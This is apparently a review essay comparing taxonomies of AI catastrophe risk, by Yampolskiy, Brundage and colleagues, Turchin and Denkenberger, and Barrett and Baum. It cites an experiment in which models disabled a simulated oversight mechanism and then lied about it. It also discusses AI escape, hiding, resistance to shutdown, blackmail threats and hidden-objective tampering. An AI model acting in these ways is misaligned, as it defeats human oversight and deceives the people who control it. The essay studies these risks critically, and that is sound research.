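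But other critics doubt that anyone will be able to build such powerful AI, and if they are right, malicious designers won't be able to either. Yampolskiy also concludes only that the critics cannot undermine AI safety research as a "significant subfield of cybersecurity". A sceptic could agree, spend more on computer security and still see no need to study how machines acquire goals. Yampolskiy could answer that the two kinds of work overlap, because some safeguards, such as confinement, may help regardless of how a system became dangerous.

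### Possible builders and warning signs

Pistono and Yampolskiy take their approach from cybersecurity, where researchers publish attacks as well as defences so that others can fix the weaknesses. They promise to leave out any non-obvious details that would help an attacker and could not be fixed quickly. They also ask other researchers to publish solutions before releasing problematic code.

Pistono and Yampolskiy name eleven groups that might create a malevolent AI. Armed forces, governments, corporations and would-be world rulers might want dominance. Hackers might want to steal or sabotage, and criminals might want to avoid responsibility for their crimes. Doomsday cults, suicidal people and psychopaths in search of fame might want destruction. The last two groups are people who ignore precautions because they deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who create problems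 to protect their funding. Pistono and Yampolskiy stress that there could be many attempts but give no figures.

Few of these groups would want an AI with every possible defect. An army wants weapons that obey it, so it would not want one that refused to shut down. People who deny the risk don't intend any harm, so their failures would count as design mistakes in the matrix. The list is better evidence that many people might misuse AI than that many would build the maximally unfriendly system Yampolskiy had in mind.

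One of the two institutional warning signs that Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss in detail is the absence of an oversight board. They propose that experts review each research project to decide whether it could lead to AGI, much as society restricts research on human cloning and biochemical weapons. They doubt that a board would stop AGI, but think it could slow development. A group with bad intentions would benefit from public confusion about the risks, or from a single country staying outside an international agreement.

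The other sign is closed development, in which outsiders cannot inspect the software or hardware. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that secrecy leaves security flaws undiscovered and lets a malicious group work unobserved under the protection of patents, trade secrets or "national security". They welcome the founding of OpenAI, then a new non-profit with more than $1 billion in pledges, as a promising step.

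Neither sign distinguishes malice from carelessness. Pistono and Yampolskiy introduce both as "design mistakes", in a passage about developers who are ill-informed but not malevolent. Closed development would also be a poor warning sign today, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

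Pistono and Yampolskiy also concede that open code could help people with little technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models without monitoring.

### Severity and likelihood

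Even if deliberate design could do the most harm, it might not be the most important problem, because importance also depends on likelihood. Suppose a malicious AI would kill ten million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given year, while an accident would kill one million and has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of deaths would be 1,000 a year from malice and 10,000 from accidents. These figures are invented, but Yampolskiy gives none that would rule them out.

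His best defence comes from computer security. Attackers search for the weakest point in a system, so the record of past accidents may be a poor guide to what an attacker will achieve. The overall risk also grows with the number of attackers, even if each has only a small chance of success. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten groups, it is about 1 per cent.

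The number of capable groups therefore matters a great deal. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is too much for most cults or lone criminals. They could still steal, modify or misuse a system that someone else built. The argument from numbers is thus much stronger for the corruption of existing AI (cell b) than for malevolent design from the start (cell a).

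Yampolskiy also gives no estimate to support his claim that spontaneous rebellion is probably the least likely path. In The Conversation, he calls deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and environmental causes all "much more likely". The inclusion of environmental causes is surprising, since he had considered his own examples of them, such as cosmic rays, improbable. The ranking is defensible if "rebellion" means the whole science-fiction story, from self-awareness to a decision to destroy humanity, because a story with several necessary steps is less likely than any one of them.

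However, a system could resist control without self-awareness or hatred. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The test was artificial and did not measure how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But ranking the film version last is little evidence of how likely this less dramatic kind of failure is.

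### Whether a malicious designer could control the result

Deliberate design works only if the designer gets roughly the system they wanted. Well-meaning developers cannot yet be sure of this because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do after training. A criminal using the same methods would have the same problem. If an AI built to rob banks instead disempowered everyone, including its builder, the outcome would be due more to error than to malice.

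Bengio and colleagues consider people who might direct an AI to escape human control. Some might be malicious, some might think that humans should have less control, and others might object on ethical grounds to restricting AI systems, like the machine-rights campaigners in Yampolskiy's cell b. It is uncertain how common these motives are, or whether such people could direct future systems to escape control. Bengio and colleagues say that a "more common concern" is misalignment, in which a system tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society.

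A defender of Yampolskiy can reply that destruction requires less control than most other aims. A cult that wants everyone dead could tolerate large errors that would defeat a government trying to rule the world. So the problem of control is a greater obstacle for groups that want power, which are also the most likely to have the money.

Progress on control could make deliberate harm more important. A method that made AI reliably follow its operator's instructions would prevent many accidents, but it would also work for malicious operators. Yampolskiy's ranking is therefore more plausible if researchers have solved the control problem.

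### From malevolent AI to malicious use

Criminals can do harm with AI that is neither superintelligent nor defective. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) focuses on this possibility. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors, including Yampolskiy. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone uses or compromises AI to undermine other people's security. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and careless races between developers.

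In Yampolskiy's matrix, an AI that enforces a regime's laws exactly as its makers intended counts as a "mistake". Brundage and colleagues don't classify it that way, because they judge harm from the victim's point of view.

Yampolskiy reasoned from the worst system someone could design, whereas Brundage and colleagues reasoned mainly from how AI could reduce the labour and skill an attack requires. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker researches each victim to write a personalised fraudulent message. If the research takes two hours, one criminal can approach 20 people in a 40-hour week. Software that did the research and writing could approach thousands, and people who lacked the skill or didn't speak the victim's language could use it. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected AI to expand existing threats. They also expected new kinds of attack, and a shift towards attacks that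 are more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. They applied this analysis to digital, physical and political security.

On severity, Brundage and colleagues came close to reversing Yampolskiy's emphasis. They thought the largest attacks would be the least likely, because governments and large companies have the most to lose and can afford the best defences. They added that this depends on how quickly attackers and defenders make progress. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would be less well protected.

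They also took a different view of openness from Pistono and Yampolskiy. Besides asking policymakers and researchers to work together on misuse, they suggested studying whether some AI research needs a risk assessment before publication, and whether providers could offer customers a capability without revealing its technical details. Their conclusion warns that powerful future systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, a concern Pistono and Yampolskiy had expressed with the same phrase two years earlier.

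### Findings on malicious use in 2026

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had done. They do not rank malicious use as the worst of the three. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of 2026.

Fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images are the best-documented harms. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Nobody has reliable figures for the total harm, partly because victims are often reluctant to report it.

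There is also strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers, much as Brundage and colleagues had predicted. So far, attackers have mostly used AI to speed up or scale up existing methods. Bengio and colleagues cannot say whether AI has increased the overall number of attacks, because better detection could also explain the rise in detected attacks.

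The evidence on political manipulation comes mainly from experiments. In one with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda increased agreement with its claims by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. But only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory.

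Biological weapons could cause far greater harm, but AI's effect on this risk is much less certain. According to the 2025 report, one company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Later that year, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. One model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Studies of how much AI helps people, compared with the internet alone, have had mixed results, and attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The risk may be growing, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 expert statement warning that better AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

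Yampolskiy's original fear most closely resembles what Bengio and colleagues call tampering, which means interfering with an AI system's development to change how it later behaves. Researchers have trained systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that an attacker could do this to a system in practice. Some researchers worry that a small group could secretly gain influence over very capable models this way, while others expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

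## Turchin and Denkenberger's classification by stage and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification has eight stages, compared with two in Yampolskiy's matrix, and they run from the AI of 2018 to one that has spread across the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger combine these with ten kinds of agency, meaning whose choices bring about the catastrophe. They include only global catastrophes that result in human extinction or the end of civilisation, which excludes most of what Yampolskiy had collected, such as a system that learns to swear.

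### From the 2015 map to the journal article

The scheme began as a diagram. Turchin, who works for the Science for Life Extension Foundation, likes to make exhaustive lists. In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, he describes collecting about 100 ways humanity could die out and sorting them by mechanism and historical epoch. He wanted something like a periodic table that would help him predict risks nobody had thought of.

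He then made a similar map for AI and first showed it, in Russian, at a LessWrong meetup in Moscow in June 2015. The English version is a LessWrong post, *A Map*, subtitled "AGI Failures Modes and Levels". The post is dated 10 July 2015 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, also carried the post. Yampolskiy dates this copy to 10 July 2015 and cites it under a title that includes "55 ways we can be obliterated", but the web address in the same citation ends in 20150610, which would mean 10 June. July is much more likely, because the IEET text, a lightly corrected copy of the LessWrong post, refers to the Moscow meetup "in June 2015" as a past event, which would be odd wording on 10 June. The digits do seem to be a date, since those in the address of IEET's copy of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey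 match the date on the page, so somebody probably typed 06 instead of 07.

Turchin took most of the ideas in the map from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel's blog and a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit, and added some of his own. The post lists failures in the same order as the later article, from those before self-improvement to those during takeoff and those after an AI has taken over the world. It does not mention agency, the article's second axis.

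Denkenberger worked at Tennessee State University, Baum and Barrett's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The journal *AI & Society* published Turchin and Denkenberger's article online on 3 May 2018 and in print in 2020.

### Eight stages

The stages follow Yudkowsky and Bostrom's story of a single AI that becomes a singleton.

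| Level | Stage | State of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow AI** | Current narrow AI | It plays games or drives cars and does not improve itself. |
| | Robotic brains | It runs home robots, cars or military drones and has some command of language. |
| **Young AI** | Human-level AI | It starts to improve itself, probably with its makers' help. |
| | Treacherous turn | It turns against its makers. |
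| | Jailed AI | It has turned, but its makers still confine it. |
| | Hidden AI | It has escaped onto the internet but is too weak to take over. |
| **Mature AI** | Singleton AI | It rules the Earth. |
| | Galactic AI | It spreads through space. |

Turchin and Denkenberger present the middle level, young AI, as the new element in their classification. A young AI is slightly above human level and already improving itself, but it does not yet hold global power and has to fight for its survival. They allow that an AI might skip some stages.

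They chose this axis because an AI's power should grow over time, so the stage at which a catastrophe could happen indicates how long people have to prepare. For dates, they relied on a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The surveyed researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and about 10 per cent of them expected it as early as 2023. Turchin and Denkenberger thought robotic brains could appear from 2024, and their table dates the singleton to 2100.

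Those dates record what people believed in 2017. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the 50 per cent date had moved 14 years earlier, to 2047. The order of the stages could still be right, but anyone who had planned safety work around the original dates would have over a decade less time than they expected.

### Ten kinds of agency

The other axis extends a division by Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction. Torres sorted the people who might cause a catastrophe into those who would do so by mistake ("error") and those who would do so because they want to kill everyone ("terror"). The pairing became familiar enough that Natalie Jones titled her chapter on global justice in *The Era of Global Risk* "Beyond 'Error and Terror'".

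Turchin and Denkenberger thought that two important relationships between human will and catastrophe were missing. One involves people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, without blundering or wanting mass death, like a scientist who performs a dangerous experiment that could bring fame. Turchin and Denkenberger put "rational" in quotation marks for such people, who ignore how many others are taking the same risk. If 20 companies each accept an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

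The other missing relationship involves several agents whose individually reasonable choices combine to cause a disaster. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to spend another year on testing, but each expects to lose everything if its rival launches first. Both launch early, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither can improve its position by waiting alone. A rule for only one laboratory would let the other win the race, so the remedy has to cover both.

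Because AI may itself become an agent, the full table has ten columns, shown here as rows with one example each.

| Kind of agency | How the catastrophe comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A programmer or operator makes a mistake. | Someone gives a robotic army the wrong command. |
| Human terror | People use AI to kill on a huge scale. | Attackers release swarms of small armed drones. |
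| "Rational" risk-taking | People gamble with everyone's safety for their own gain. | Companies adopt untested AI early. |
| AI errors and bugs | The AI malfunctions. | A singleton halts. |
| Non-aligned AI | The AI's goal has nothing to do with human values. | An AI maximises paperclips. |
| Wrongly aligned AI | The AI misinterprets human values. | An AI maximises smiles instead of happiness. |
| AI aligned with malevolent humans | The AI does what harmful people want. | Its makers program an AI to be evil. |
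| Many agents | The interaction of several agents does the harm. | Two AIs enter a cold war. |
| Tool or oracle AI | An AI without agency produces something that looks good but is not. | An AI designs a superaddictive drug. |
| AI non-existence | No AI is there to prevent another catastrophe. | Other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled. |

This axis is meant to show where prevention should be aimed. For "rational" risk-taking, the target is the owners of large AI companies. For non-aligned AI, Turchin and Denkenberger would blame AI safety researchers, or the organisation that built the system without enough safety research. An arms race requires measures that affect the whole of society. The axis improves on Yampolskiy's "by mistake" column, which groups careless programmers with reckless company owners, even though training might help the programmers and only regulation or liability is likely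 to restrain the owners.

The axis works only if a catastrophe has one main cause. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that accidents such as Chernobyl result from errors at several levels, from missing regulation to operators' mistakes, but they argue that most have a main contributor and that prevention should focus on it. Their example of the fatal 2018 Uber crash casts doubt on this, because they attribute the crash to human error by the safety driver but also use it to argue for better pedestrian recognition in the software.

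### Narrow AI: viruses and infrastructure

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a narrow AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to plan the conquest of the world. They imagine a computer virus that can adapt to many types of hardware and write a convincing message in the style of the victim's colleagues. It would be superhuman only at finding weaknesses in software and deceiving people.

The harm a computer virus did would depend on the machines it infected. A virus in an office computer can destroy documents, but one in the systems that run power, transport and food production could cut off things people need to live. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect the danger to grow as more equipment goes online, particularly if superintelligence is slow to arrive. To threaten the whole world, a virus would have to infect either hardware spread across the globe or a smaller number of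 machines with global reach, such as nuclear weapons control systems.

Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a virus affecting only one kind of system would not cause extinction. Extinction would probably require many viruses at once or a single one that infected almost every computer, and its makers would have to design it to do as much damage as possible. A state might build such a weapon against an enemy and then lose control of it. If the viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies could keep up, and people could turn off the most vulnerable equipment. The scenario therefore depends on surprise as well as the virus's abilities.

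Turchin and Denkenberger cite as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry and Petya ransomware outbreaks of 2017. These incidents showed that malicious software can wreck machinery and spread around the world within days. They were much smaller than the loss of a whole society's computers, and they provide little evidence about whether a society would collapse completely after such a loss or recover with terrible losses.

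Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a future form of ransomware that could keep the money it extorted and pay people to spread it and add new features. It could then improve without being able to write its own code. They list this under AI errors and bugs, but a criminal would presumably have created the program on purpose, so one of the human columns fits at least as well.

Other narrow-AI scenarios are slow. In one, automated companies trade mostly with each other until the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to species dying out when competitors take over their habitat, and think humans could become an "endangered species" in about 100 years. The column for many agents is useful here because no single company would have caused the outcome or could prevent it alone. Ordinary politics might well prevent it, though, since people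 would have decades to notice and to tax or restrict the machines.

The column for AI non-existence is the hardest to justify, because an AI that does not exist has not become dangerous by any pathway. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that superintelligence is humanity's best protection against mature biotechnology, so a ban or long delay could leave thousands of people able to create new pathogens with nobody able to stop them. This is a reasonable argument that delay could do harm, but the pathogens would be the cause of death. Treating the absence of AI as a cause of catastrophe would mean treating the absence of any useful invention the same way.

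### Young AI under time pressure

Unlike a mature AI, a young one has limited abilities. It also has little time, because its owners may switch it off and rival AIs may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, would dominate its behaviour. A paperclip maximizer and a truly benevolent AI would behave almost identically at first, since each would have to put off working on its final goal.

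Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a less capable AI could be more dangerous than a more capable one. A mature AI with advanced technology could probably take over the world without killing anyone, while a young AI would have to use cruder methods and might start a catastrophe to stop other teams from finishing their own AIs. They therefore expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs reach global power.

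*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a companion chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger, lists the opponents a self-improving AI would face. Its owners could shut it down or start a second copy with different goals. Nation states have armies and, increasingly, AI of their own. Other teams might produce a rival AI or already have done so. Even an AI that had defeated all of these might prepare for enemies it had never met, such as an AI built by aliens.

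A confined AI could do harm without escaping. Turchin and Denkenberger retell a story from Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae* about an oracle, an AI that only gives advice. People ask it how to stop population growth. It recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate two genes in a dangerous combination. Checking each recommendation separately would not have revealed the danger. The oracle searched for the best solution without intending harm. The story could illustrate an AI without agency, a wrongly aligned AI or a human error in choosing the goal, which shows how much agency depends on the point of view.

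Blackmail is another possible method. In the 1950s the strategist Herman Kahn discussed a "doomsday machine", a weapon that could kill everyone and that its owner could use to threaten the world. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI might make such a threat if it maximised expected utility. Suppose the AI counts victory as a gain of V and extinction as a loss of L, and expects a 99% chance of having to carry out the threat. The threat's expected utility is 0.01V − 0.99L, which is positive whenever V is more than 99 times L. If the AI's utility has no upper limit, because it imagines happy people filling the universe, V can always be large enough.

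The calculation is correct for a particular design, but an AI with a limit on how much any outcome can be worth, or a firm rule against threatening people, would not reach the same conclusion. The claim that all young AIs would behave alike also depends on their design. In the companion chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger write more carefully that an AI will seek power over its rivals if its goals are unbounded or require its own long-term existence. A system whose task was to finish one piece of research by Friday and then stop would have much less reason to fight anyone.

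It is also unclear how many AIs would pass through the jailed and hidden stages. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage, because it does not waste resources on hiding and fighting. Such an AI could cooperate until it was fully superintelligent and only then turn against its owners. It would never be a weak fugitive under time pressure, and the most dangerous part of the paper's timeline would not occur.

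### The seven-day estimate

A young AI has to act quickly only if other AIs are close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that roughly 100 teams are trying to build AGI, that all of them are within two years of each other, and that their successes are spread evenly over that period. They therefore put the typical gap between successes at about seven days (730 days divided by 100).

They call this a median, but 7.3 days is the average gap, and the two are equal only if the teams succeed at exactly regular intervals. If each team instead succeeds on a random day in the two years, some successes bunch together and others are far apart. The chance that a gap lasts longer than t days is (1 − t/730)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to one half gives a median gap of 730 × (1 − 2^(−1/100)), or about 5 days. The second AI has a 13 per cent chance of arriving within a day of the first, and a less than 2 per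 cent chance of arriving more than a month later.

In the companion chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger assume 1,000 teams and a period of one year, and get a gap of about eight hours. This estimate depends almost entirely on those two numbers, neither of which they measured. They add that most of the teams probably work on narrow AI, and mention elsewhere that the field has only about ten main players.

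| Teams | Period | Gap at regular intervals | Median gap with random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 8.8 hours | 6 hours |
| 100 | 2 years | 7.3 days | 5 days |
| 100 | 10 years | 36.5 days | 25 days |
| 10 | 2 years | 73 days | 49 days |

An even spread also makes a close finish more likely than some other patterns would. If the 100 dates instead followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, about 211 days, most teams would succeed near the middle of the period and few would succeed early, when the first AI appears. The average gap between the first and second AI would then be about 76 days, ten times the gap under an even spread.

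Turchin and Denkenberger reply that the teams would react to each other. If one starts its AI, a rival may rush to start its own before it is ready. As examples of close races, they note that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone patents within hours of each other, and that the Soviet probe Luna 15 reached the Moon at almost the same time as Apollo 11. Such reactions could shorten the gap, but two famous close races are weak evidence, because few people remember the many inventions whose second inventor was years behind and gave up.

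How much the gap matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If an AI's abilities doubled every day, a seven-day lead would make it 128 times as capable as its rival. If they doubled every 30 days, the same lead would make it only about 18 per cent more capable. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a week is enough for a decisive lead because a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself. The companion chapter contrasts Bostrom, who expects the leader to pull further ahead, with Yampolskiy, who has argued that progress in intelligence may slow down as it continues, which would let others catch up.

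The estimate is therefore best treated as an illustration rather than as evidence that the gap between competitors will be a week. Fast self-improvement does not automatically produce a single winner, because the size of that gap also matters.

### Wars between AIs

If several AIs take off together, they may share the world or fight over it. Turchin and Denkenberger think researchers had neglected the possibility of conflict because most expected either one dominant AI or several that would negotiate and merge. They describe conflicts ranging from hacking and economic attrition to open warfare, which would be the most dangerous for humans. People could die even if no AI targeted them, just as a nuclear winter after a war between superpowers could kill people in neutral countries.

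An AI that cared about humans could make them less safe if it had a hostile rival. The rival could threaten to release a lethal virus unless the friendly AI gave way. The threat would be pointless against an AI that was indifferent to human deaths. Two friendly AIs might also fight, even though humans would probably have been fine under either one alone. One might value only humans and the other all living beings, or one might protect people's freedom to choose while the other tried to make them happy against their will. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such conflicts to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

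The main counterargument is that war is wasteful, so two very intelligent opponents should prefer a deal that gives each what it would expect to win by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 per cent of the original total from war and 50 per cent from an equal split. MIRI researchers had studied how programs might cooperate by reading each other's source code, which would let each check that the other would keep to a deal.

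Turchin and Denkenberger answer that an AI could show its rival fake code. This is a serious problem, because the deal is better than war only if both sides keep it. But human states can't read each other's thoughts either, and they still make some lasting agreements, backed by inspections and the threat of retaliation. Whether AIs would do better or worse is an open question, and the article does not model such negotiations.

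If takeoff is slow, an AI might merge with a government or an army instead of replacing it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the resulting "AI-states" to inherit existing borders and values, so conflicts between them could resemble today's.

### Failures of a benevolent AI

The later stages include AIs whose makers meant well and, in a sense, succeeded. The standard example is the smile maximizer from Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard. Turchin and Denkenberger add several less obvious ways an AI that is trying to be good could kill everyone.

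Some pathways involve the AI's beliefs instead of its goals. An AI that wanted people to be happy might come to believe in an afterlife and decide to kill them so that they could go there. It might also give too much weight to tiny probabilities, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that 10²³ people will suffer in the future unless it kills everyone now. The expected number of people suffering is then 100 billion, more than ten times the number alive today. Comparing expected numbers alone favours the killing, although almost anyone would take that as a sign that something had gone wrong.

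An AI could also misunderstand whom it was supposed to help. If it counted animals, computers or beings not yet born as "humans", it might decide that the people now alive were a threat to the rest. If its definition were too narrow, it might protect only some people.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one proposal for avoiding such mistakes. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that there may be no single answer. Different people's values might never converge, or the AI might settle on whatever most cultures have shared, including a taste for war. They joke that an AI that learned human values from the most popular television series of 2016 would build the world of *Game of Thrones*. The joke illustrates that what people watch or do is poor evidence of how they want to live.

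Many of the other failures in this group would not meet Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of a catastrophe. An AI might redesign people to be happier but less creative, keep them in something like a comfortable prison to prevent injuries, or do them good in a way they could not understand. These outcomes might be terrible, but people would survive them, and Turchin and Denkenberger begin by excluding the distortion of human values from their subject. They also exclude technological unemployment but still give it a cell in the table.

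### Late-stage halting

In the last group of scenarios, an AI that already runs the world stops working. People might by then depend on it for food, medicine and protection from other dangers, so its failure could kill them even if it had never harmed anyone. Robots it had controlled might also carry on without supervision.

Some of the causes are technical. Like Yampolskiy, Turchin and Denkenberger consider a chance physical event that flips a bit in the AI's description of its goal. The AI could also introduce bugs whenever it rewrote itself, or its first programmers could have left one that mattered only much later. Parts of the AI might compete with each other, as happened on a small scale in Eurisko, an early-1980s program that could modify its own rules. They report that a rule that copied itself made the program fail. They hope that a superhuman AI would find ways to recover from most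 bugs, perhaps with a "safe mode" like that of ordinary computers.

They also appeal to Alan Turing's halting problem, and conclude that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. This goes further than Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Programmers can still prove the answer for many particular programs, such as one that counts to ten and stops. An AI's designers might likewise be able to prove that certain critical parts would keep running.

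The other causes are philosophical and come directly from the 2015 map. The hitthelimit blog had suggested that every sufficiently complex AI eventually halts, which might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. In *A Map*, Turchin doubts that halting is the whole explanation but takes the idea seriously. An AI might notice that no observation can prove that it ought to do anything. If it concluded that its goals were arbitrary and could edit them, it might reduce them to nothing and stop. Turchin writes that the same thought troubled him badly when he was 16, and that pain, instinct and emotion, rather than logic, keep people going.

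A good reply to this argument is that if facts alone cannot show that an AI ought to make paperclips, they cannot show that it ought to stop either. A system that already has a goal can keep pursuing it without justifying it, just as a chess program plays to win without justifying that goal. An AI would halt for this reason only if its designers had made it look for a justification and stop when it found none. Turchin and Denkenberger think the risk is greater for designs that can change their own goals, but they consider late-stage halting improbable overall.

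In *AGI safety solutions map*, a companion to the failure map, Turchin suggests using this idea as a defence, by hiding "philosophical landmines" in problems given to a dangerous AI so that it would halt while trying to solve them. Relying on this would be risky, since the AI might skip the problem.

### The timeline as a baseline

The scheme works best if AI develops roughly as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected. Four of the eight stages describe one system that begins to improve itself, rebels, is confined and hides. If many companies improved their systems gradually over decades, with people doing part of the work, there might be no single moment of rebellion and no system in hiding. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss slow and multiple takeoffs in the text, but their table has no separate rows for them.

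The stages also place AIs on a single scale of power, from below human level to far above it. Today's general-purpose models fit this scale badly because they work across too many domains to be narrow AI, and they can outperform specialists at one task while making elementary mistakes at another. An AI could therefore have some dangerous abilities of a later stage while lacking others that Turchin and Denkenberger assign to an earlier one.

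A deeper problem is that a risk can arise at one stage and do its damage at another, which makes it unclear where the risk belongs. The table lists a paperclip maximizer at the singleton stage, when it does its damage, but its makers would have chosen its goal much earlier. In *A Map*, Turchin writes that a thousand paperclips are useful, a trillion are useless, and 10³⁰ are a threat to human existence. At a gram each, 10³⁰ paperclips would weigh more than 160 times as much as the Earth. The AI has the same goal of making more paperclips throughout, and only its power to pursue that goal changes.

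Turchin raised the paperclip example against an argument he attributes to Goertzel, that if an AI acquires a bad goal before it becomes powerful, people should have a short period in which to see the problem and switch it off. In the companion map, Turchin imagines an AI that improves its IQ from 50 to 90, which is enough to start misbehaving but not to hide it. This period would be useful only if the goal looked bad from the beginning, and the paperclip goal does not.

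This weakens the case for using stages to estimate preparation time. If the singleton arrives in 2100 but its makers settle its goals in 2060, people have until 2060 to get them right, but the table gives the later date. Yampolskiy's rows are similarly ambiguous between when a flaw enters a system and when it does harm. Turchin later said that his scheme classifies an AI's outward behaviour rather than what goes wrong inside it, which partly explains the placement but makes the scheme less useful for tracing causes.

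### Empty cells

Turchin and Denkenberger's table has eight stages and ten kinds of agency, and 26 of its 80 cells contain an example. The two rows for narrow AI have examples in 12 of 20 cells, and the two rows for mature AI have them in 8 of 20. The four rows for young AI, the level where the danger is supposed to peak, have examples in only 6 of 40 cells.

In *AGI safety solutions map*, Turchin writes that any systematisation creates "free cells" for which people can invent new entries. Chemists could use gaps in the periodic table to predict unknown elements because an element's position reflects regularities in its chemical properties. No comparable regularity connects an AI's stage with the kind of agency involved, so a gap in Turchin and Denkenberger's table could mean several things. The combination might be impossible, nobody might have thought of an example, or Turchin and Denkenberger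 might have left one out, since they withheld some narrow-AI scenarios that could give terrorists ideas.

At least some of the gaps in the table are easy to fill. It has no examples of human error after the narrow-AI stages, but the article itself describes bugs left by the first programmers that disable a singleton much later. It also has no example of human terror at the singleton stage, although a group that wanted to end civilisation could try to sabotage an AI on which everyone depended. Turchin and Denkenberger say that their classification helped them identify several overlooked risks, but this does not establish that those risks were new to the community. The ease of adding entries suggests that the table is useful for brainstorming but does not reliably show which combinations can occur.

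Turchin and Denkenberger describe their classification in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction they write that people can map the future by "creating exhaustive taxonomies", but they soon add, more accurately, that their list probably omits some of the most serious risks.

### Missing probabilities

Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of the risks to future work. They make a few qualitative comparisons, judging that drones are more likely to destabilise the world than to wipe out humanity by themselves, and that an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had thought. Most cells in the table have no such comparison. The table could help a funder decide whom to approach about each danger, but not which danger to tackle first.

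The number of scenarios can be misleading without their probabilities. Turchin and Denkenberger count several dozen and conclude that no single solution can prevent them all. The conclusion is probably right, because better alignment would not stop a criminal from releasing a virus, and better computer security would not stop two friendly AIs from going to war. But the count adds little support, since it depends on how finely one divides the cases. An AI that takes orders literally, one that maximises smiles and one that misunderstands the word "human" count as three scenarios, but a single method for teaching machines what people mean might prevent all three.

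## Fault trees and combined scenarios

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree that shows how causes combine, which neither the matrix nor the stage scheme can do. Barrett and Baum call it ASI-PATH, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2017.

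Fault trees come from engineering. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. Barrett and Baum had already worked with a colleague on the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which analysts have also studied with fault trees. Barrett and Baum thought superintelligence was less unusual than it looked, since it too involves people, the technology they develop and the conditions under which that technology fails.

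### Six conditions for a catastrophe

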